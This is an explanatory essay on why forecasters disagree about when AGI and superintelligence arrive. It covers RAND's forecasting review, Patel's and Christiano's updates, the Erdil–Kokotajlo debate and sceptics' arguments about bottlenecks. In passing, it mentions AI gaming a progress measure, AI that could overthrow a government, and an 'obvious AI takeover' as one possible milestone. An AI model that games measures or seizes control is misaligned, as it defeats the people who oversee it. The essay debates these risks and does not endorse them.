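In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the research organisation RAND reviewed the methods people use to predict human-level AI and called the field's infrastructure immature. Language models wrote most of the first draft, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. The review identifies several gaps:

- Too few forecasts have reached their deadlines to show whose probabilities are reliable.
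- Benchmarks wear out quickly, often within two years, and their questions can leak into training data.
- Outsiders have no continuous view of what the newest models can do.
- Nobody independent regularly tests the most influential forecasting models.

The AI Futures Project publishes its model and invites people to change the numbers, which is more than most forecasters do, but the people who choose the inputs also adjust the results and grade the predictions. RAND recommends that outsiders challenge the main assumptions of such models, test how much the results change when the inputs do, and compare predictions with outcomes.

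RAND makes a weaker argument when it says the shift to earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent methods. Surveys, prediction markets and computing models work differently, but the people behind them saw the same AI releases and often read the same forecasts. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that opinion has moved, but weaker evidence that it is right.

The review also recommends choosing observable triggers in advance, so that planners know when to reconsider their assumptions. One example is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The longest time horizon METR has measured is 27 hours. If the trend continued, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about spring 2027, though only at a 50% success rate. Another trigger is AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. In September, Anthropic said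 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development.

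## Why do informed people still disagree?

Dwarkesh Patel and Arvind Narayanan drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, listed Claude's 26% share among his reasons for thinking that AI would soon match the best human AI researchers. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was glad that Anthropic had published the chart, but didn't think it implied that an intelligence explosion or superintelligence was anywhere close. Neither man disputes the number, so a more accurate one probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

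### People who changed their minds

Patel came to expect advanced AI sooner, and most of that change took three months. In 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

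If his 60% assumed a constant yearly chance, it implied a little over a one-in-four chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Raising that to better than even takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. Superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, so he must have updated by more than that.

He was persuaded partly by direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, including METR's findings at Anthropic. He also cites OpenAI's figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Those figures measure what the agents cost, though, and the researchers may not have got seven times as much done.

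Patel's main argument is about mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is starting to automate proof but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities, and that they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a proof largely for the ideas it leads to, but an AI company can use a training method that works without knowing why.

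His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers already knew about its main ingredient, a technique called attention. AI that knows many neighbouring fields and can keep trying combinations of ideas might find a lot of inventions like this.

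This is a good reason to expect AI to do useful research, but a weaker reason to expect the pace to keep rising. If the typical discovery could have come two years sooner, AI that makes such discoveries immediately would produce a one-time gain of two years' progress. Patel expects a single year to contain as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years. The other four years or so of progress would have to come from discoveries that were not already possible. Testing those ideas may also be slow, since a computer can check a proof with little computation but a training method may need an expensive experiment.

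Patel replied to some of his readers on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Cindy Wu had complained that he skipped the hard part: someone first has to define a measure that captures real progress and that the AI can't game. Patel thinks researchers already have good measures. The simplest is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others include how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on material from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

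He also described a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of why pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They found that better data explained more of the improvement than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because people got better at filtering it and producing synthetic text, both of which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

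That is a reasonable answer for pretraining, where the measure is simple. But Wu's objection still looks strong for the rest of AI research, because METR's staff found models bad at designing good tests.

Another reader, who uses AI at work all day, said he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel largely agreed with him. He had spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they learn poorly, and he still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos. But he now thinks these weaknesses matter less, because AI might get very good at AI research first, and its other weaknesses would then disappear quickly.

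Paul Christiano seems to have moved even further. When he wrote down his Olympiad forecasts, he planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to perhaps 40% if an AI won gold, which is about 3% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. In November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, as reported in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The milestones differ, but the yearly chance is about ten times as high, so the evidence that persuaded him must include much more than the medal.

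Christiano had also expected the economy to change greatly before superintelligence arrived. Economic growth is still ordinary, so superintelligence in 2027 would leave no time for such a change.

Changes of mind like these had reached military readers by 19 November. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a Defense One article named after one expert's admission, Croxton (2026) reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. People can agree that it might while disagreeing widely about how likely it is. Someone who raises their estimate from 1% to 10% has good reason to say they were seriously wrong, but still thinks superintelligence next year is unlikely.

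### People who moved less

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots will be able to do simple jobs like folding laundry at roughly human speed. Yet his median date for full automation is 2040.

In the debate that Patel hosted in late November, Erdil said he disagreed with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI makes something like ten years of progress in six months with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that this could happen, and he put the chance of it in the next three years at 10–20%. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. He expects current weaknesses, such as the huge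 amounts of data that models need, to "melt away" as progress speeds up.

Disagreement about that last step could account for the whole gap, even if the two men agreed completely about how good AI is at research. Suppose both gave full automation of AI research before 2029 a 70% chance. Kokotajlo's overall forecast of more than 50% would then imply that he thought an explosion at least 71% likely to follow, while Erdil's 20% would imply about 29%.

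This also affects how much they can learn from next year's models. Mastering unfamiliar games is close to one of the tests Patel proposed for general progress, although he was interested in how quickly a model learns them. If AI beats every game on Steam in 2027, Patel could count this as a step towards superintelligence. Erdil already expects AI to beat them, so it would give him little reason to raise his estimate of how likely an explosion is.

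Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run software across large numbers of chips (Lambert, 2026, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*). He expects experiments to get much easier and good ideas to become more valuable compared with good execution, but he doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature.

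Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They think too many people stop there instead of asking whether regulators and researchers could make trials faster, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers.

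They also have doubts about self-improvement. Most tests of automated AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models, which should show whether they are wrong.

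How much those rejected papers matter depends on whether Patel is right about AI research. If companies can make most of their progress by trying huge numbers of ideas and keeping the ones that improve a score, AI could speed up research enormously without ever writing a good paper. It can't do that if progress depends on noticing that everyone is using the wrong score.

Almost every discussion of AI safety that Noah Smith hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs is about whether self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. The more he listened, the less he thought this was the right discussion. His complaint is fair, given that he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike in any case, but the date still matters because a government can do much more to prepare in fourteen years than in fourteen months.

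In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to identify exactly what the two sides disagree about. He divides the believers' view into three claims: self-improvement is imminent, superintelligence will quickly follow, and it will soon transform the world. He says each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. He knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, and wants collective decisions to allow for the chance that the believers are right.

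This advice is sensible, but people can easily overrate the agreement on direction. Kurzweil and Good both expected machines to surpass people and transform the world, and Good's distinctive claim was about speed. Someone who accepts the direction but rejects Good's claim about speed believes in rapid progress but not in an intelligence explosion.

### Did sceptics change their story?

Williams sympathises only with what he calls responsible scepticism. This excludes people who dismiss models as fancy autocomplete, who say AI can't do things it already does, or who confidently predict that deep learning is about to "hit a wall". Gary Marcus made that phrase famous in 2022. Three years later, he dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI in mathematics, but the forecast came true.

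Most doubts now concern bottlenecks, diminishing returns, open-ended work and slow adoption. Several of these doubts are older than the results that went against Marcus, so believers would be wrong to suspect that sceptics came up with all of them after losing an earlier argument.

| Doubt in autumn 2026 | Held by | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement on fixed chips may not go far | Erdil | Published estimates of returns to research in 2024 |
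| Organisations change slowly | Kapoor and colleagues | Two of the three argued this in April 2025 |
| Automating every task won't cause a sudden jump | Narayanan | Held "for a while", by his own account |
| AI can't yet do open-ended research | Kapoor and colleagues | Relies on experiments from 2026 |
| AI will improve engineering more than ideas | Lambert | The doubt came first and the reason later |
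| The explosion is the wrong thing to discuss | Smith | Grew as he listened to the debate |

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, three months before AI won Olympiad gold. Erdil discussed his with Tamay Besiroglu in a 2025 podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, where one of them compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which took more than extra horsepower. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time, and clever AI would likewise be only one of many changes. The objection has stayed the same since then, but if the title gives Erdil's own estimate and full automation is the same milestone, his date has moved about 15 years closer.

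Lambert's case is less clear. He was often surprised when leading researchers told him that AI would be better than them at their jobs in a few years, and he says he didn't really know why he doubted it. He arrived at his explanation only later, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of it, though experts can sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is.

Earlier sceptics had mostly made claims that impressive new models couldn't refute. Walsh expected machines to surpass people and doubted only the runaway growth. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks and Hanson's expectation that rivals would share improvements don't depend on what AI can prove either. Marcus predicted what AI wouldn't do, so new models were more likely to refute him.

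A long-held doubt isn't necessarily a good one. The claim that organisations change slowly is consistent with almost any news about AI because it is so vague about timing. It has at least fitted the facts so far, since output growth and employment have stayed fairly normal while AI test scores have risen sharply.

The people invited to debate the question have also changed. In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson on whether AI would cause an intelligence explosion. It announced a new panel for October 2026 with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla, according to a sponsor's note in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*. Erdil now counts as a sceptic, though he gives an intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance within three years.

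### Different starting beliefs

Williams's first argument for scepticism is that crazy things rarely happen. Believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within the next few years. Anyone who starts out thinking this is very unlikely will need a lot of evidence to be persuaded.

Suppose three people agree that METR's findings at Anthropic are six times as likely if an explosion would follow automated AI research as if it wouldn't. They differ only in what they believed before:

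| Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 40% | 80% |

All three have applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet the gap between the most and least sceptical has grown from 39 percentage points to 74. The believer may think the sceptic has ignored the evidence, and the sceptic may think the believer has overreacted to it.

With enough evidence, people's starting points would stop mattering. Two more independent findings of the same strength would raise the most sceptical person's estimate to 69%. But METR has assessed only one company's acceleration in this much depth, and most of the forecasts that followed relied on that assessment.

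People can also reasonably disagree about how low a sceptic's initial probability should be. A very low figure makes sense for "AI will transform the world by 2030", because few things have transformed the world in four years. It is harder to defend for "AI progress would accelerate if AI did all the research". Published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold, so a person who gives that claim a 1% probability needs a specific reason, such as a belief that a shortage of chips for experiments will keep research from speeding up.

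The 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found disagreements about how soon AI will be able to do long research projects and about how a sudden acceleration in AI progress would affect society. New models can settle the first disagreement but may do little to settle the second.

### Different readings of the same evidence

Narayanan's response to Anthropic's chart was a chain of things that people confuse:

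1. delegating tasks to AI
2. automating those tasks
3. automating the whole process
4. faster progress
5. recursive self-improvement
6. an intelligence explosion

None of these steps guarantees the next, and small differences in how likely people think each one is compound. Someone who gives each step a 95% chance of leading to the next will give the whole chain 77%, while someone who gives each step 80% will give it 33%. These two people might barely notice that they disagreed if they discussed only one step.

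Narayanan supports his doubts with the example of programming. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects much the same in AI research. Companies will hand over any work they can specify as a task, and people will do the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

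He also worries about what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone gets ideas from the same few models. A similar objection is that a company staffed entirely by copies of one brilliant engineer would share all her blind spots.

METR's findings weaken part of this argument. At Anthropic, the step to faster progress has probably already happened, even though people still do the work between the tasks. The findings do much less to answer Narayanan's doubts about the last two steps in the chain.

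### Different definitions

People who argue about timelines may have different events in mind. Mowshowitz lists several, including AI gaining a particular ability, AI affecting the physical world, AI taking over AI research, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, an obvious AI takeover, and everyone dying. Years could separate the first from the last, and the later ones might never happen.

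People also use the same word to mean different things. Patel uses "superintelligence" for AI that is at least as good as the best human expert in every field, whereas Christiano uses it for AI that could overthrow a government. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technology, so they can call AI normal and still expect it to transform society. Even one person's forecasts can seem to conflict when they are about different events. A journalist could make Erdil seem relaxed about AI by quoting his median of 2040, or alarmed by quoting his 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years.

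Clearer definitions would settle some arguments, but not the main one. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different probabilities for the same event, AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029.

### Money and careers

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Companies do benefit when investors think their products are about to become extremely powerful.

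Commercial interest poorly explains whose forecasts have been right. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, while superforecasters and the public, who have nothing to sell, expected much too little progress. Commercial interest may still explain why leaders talk so much about the most dramatic possibilities.

The debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo doesn't fit the theory either. Erdil works for one of the largest AI companies and is the more sceptical of the two. Kokotajlo works for a forecasting group that doesn't sell AI models, and he wants AI companies to slow down substantially.

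Critics of the industry have professional interests too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described their neglected middle position in the post that announced STABL, a new research organisation devoted to it. The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario set in 2027, so its reputation would benefit if the scenario came true on time. People on both sides have such interests, which are a reason to check their arguments but can't show which side is right.

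Lambert suggests, more charitably, that researchers inside the companies are so confident because they see models getting dramatically better at engineering, which takes up much of their work, and expect the same improvement in the rest of the job. This could mislead people just as easily whether they stood to gain or lose money from AI's success.

### The company people keep

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the belief to a social circle rather than an industry. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they write that today's debates about AI grew out of 1990s science fiction, and they call it a scandal that Vinge's dream still shapes those debates. This is hard to reconcile with Ball's account. Today's AI companies can help spread the story, but they can't have invented it, because it was in print before they existed.

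An idea's origins are also weak evidence of whether it is true, and they don't fully determine who believes it. Smith is among the doubters, even though he says Vinge is possibly his favourite science fiction author.

Friends and colleagues can influence people more directly. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay, and a friend who does AI research gave him the transformer example. His change of mind therefore isn't independent confirmation of the AI Futures Project's forecast, though his arguments may be right.

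Whole communities can change their minds together. Early in 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, short timelines became popular across the AI world. In the second half of the year, forecasts moved later than they had been before those models came out. The podcast host Rob Wiblin asked in January 2026 whether this had all been "vibes and mood". By November, many of the same people had moved their forecasts earlier again.

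AI kept improving throughout, so at least one of these swings probably went too far. But each followed real news. The reasoning models were a surprise, and GPT-5 was then not a very large jump. People who know one another also read about the same releases on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much of a swing came from the evidence and how much from their influence on one another.

Group loyalty can also encourage people to dismiss AI. Kagan-Kans wrote in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) that the political left had convinced itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had earlier accused the left of abdicating its role in discussions of humanity's long-range future. These criticisms may have been true of left-wing writers and activists in February, but by September most American liberals were concerned that AI could end humanity, so they evidently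 weren't ignoring it.

Discussion doesn't seem to reduce disagreement much among people who already know the subject well, which suggests they disagree for reasons beyond having heard different arguments. After four months of trying to persuade one another in the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about how fast AI would improve. At the Harvard event, newcomers changed their views much more than the few self-described experts did.

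Patel expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate, but found they agreed on much more than he had thought. Both said society needs a realistic plan for AI whichever of them is right. But their probabilities still differed, and events may not resolve the difference quickly. Erdil doubts that software could improve itself very far on a fixed supply of chips. As long as AI companies keep buying more chips, even very fast progress in 2027 might not show whether he is right.
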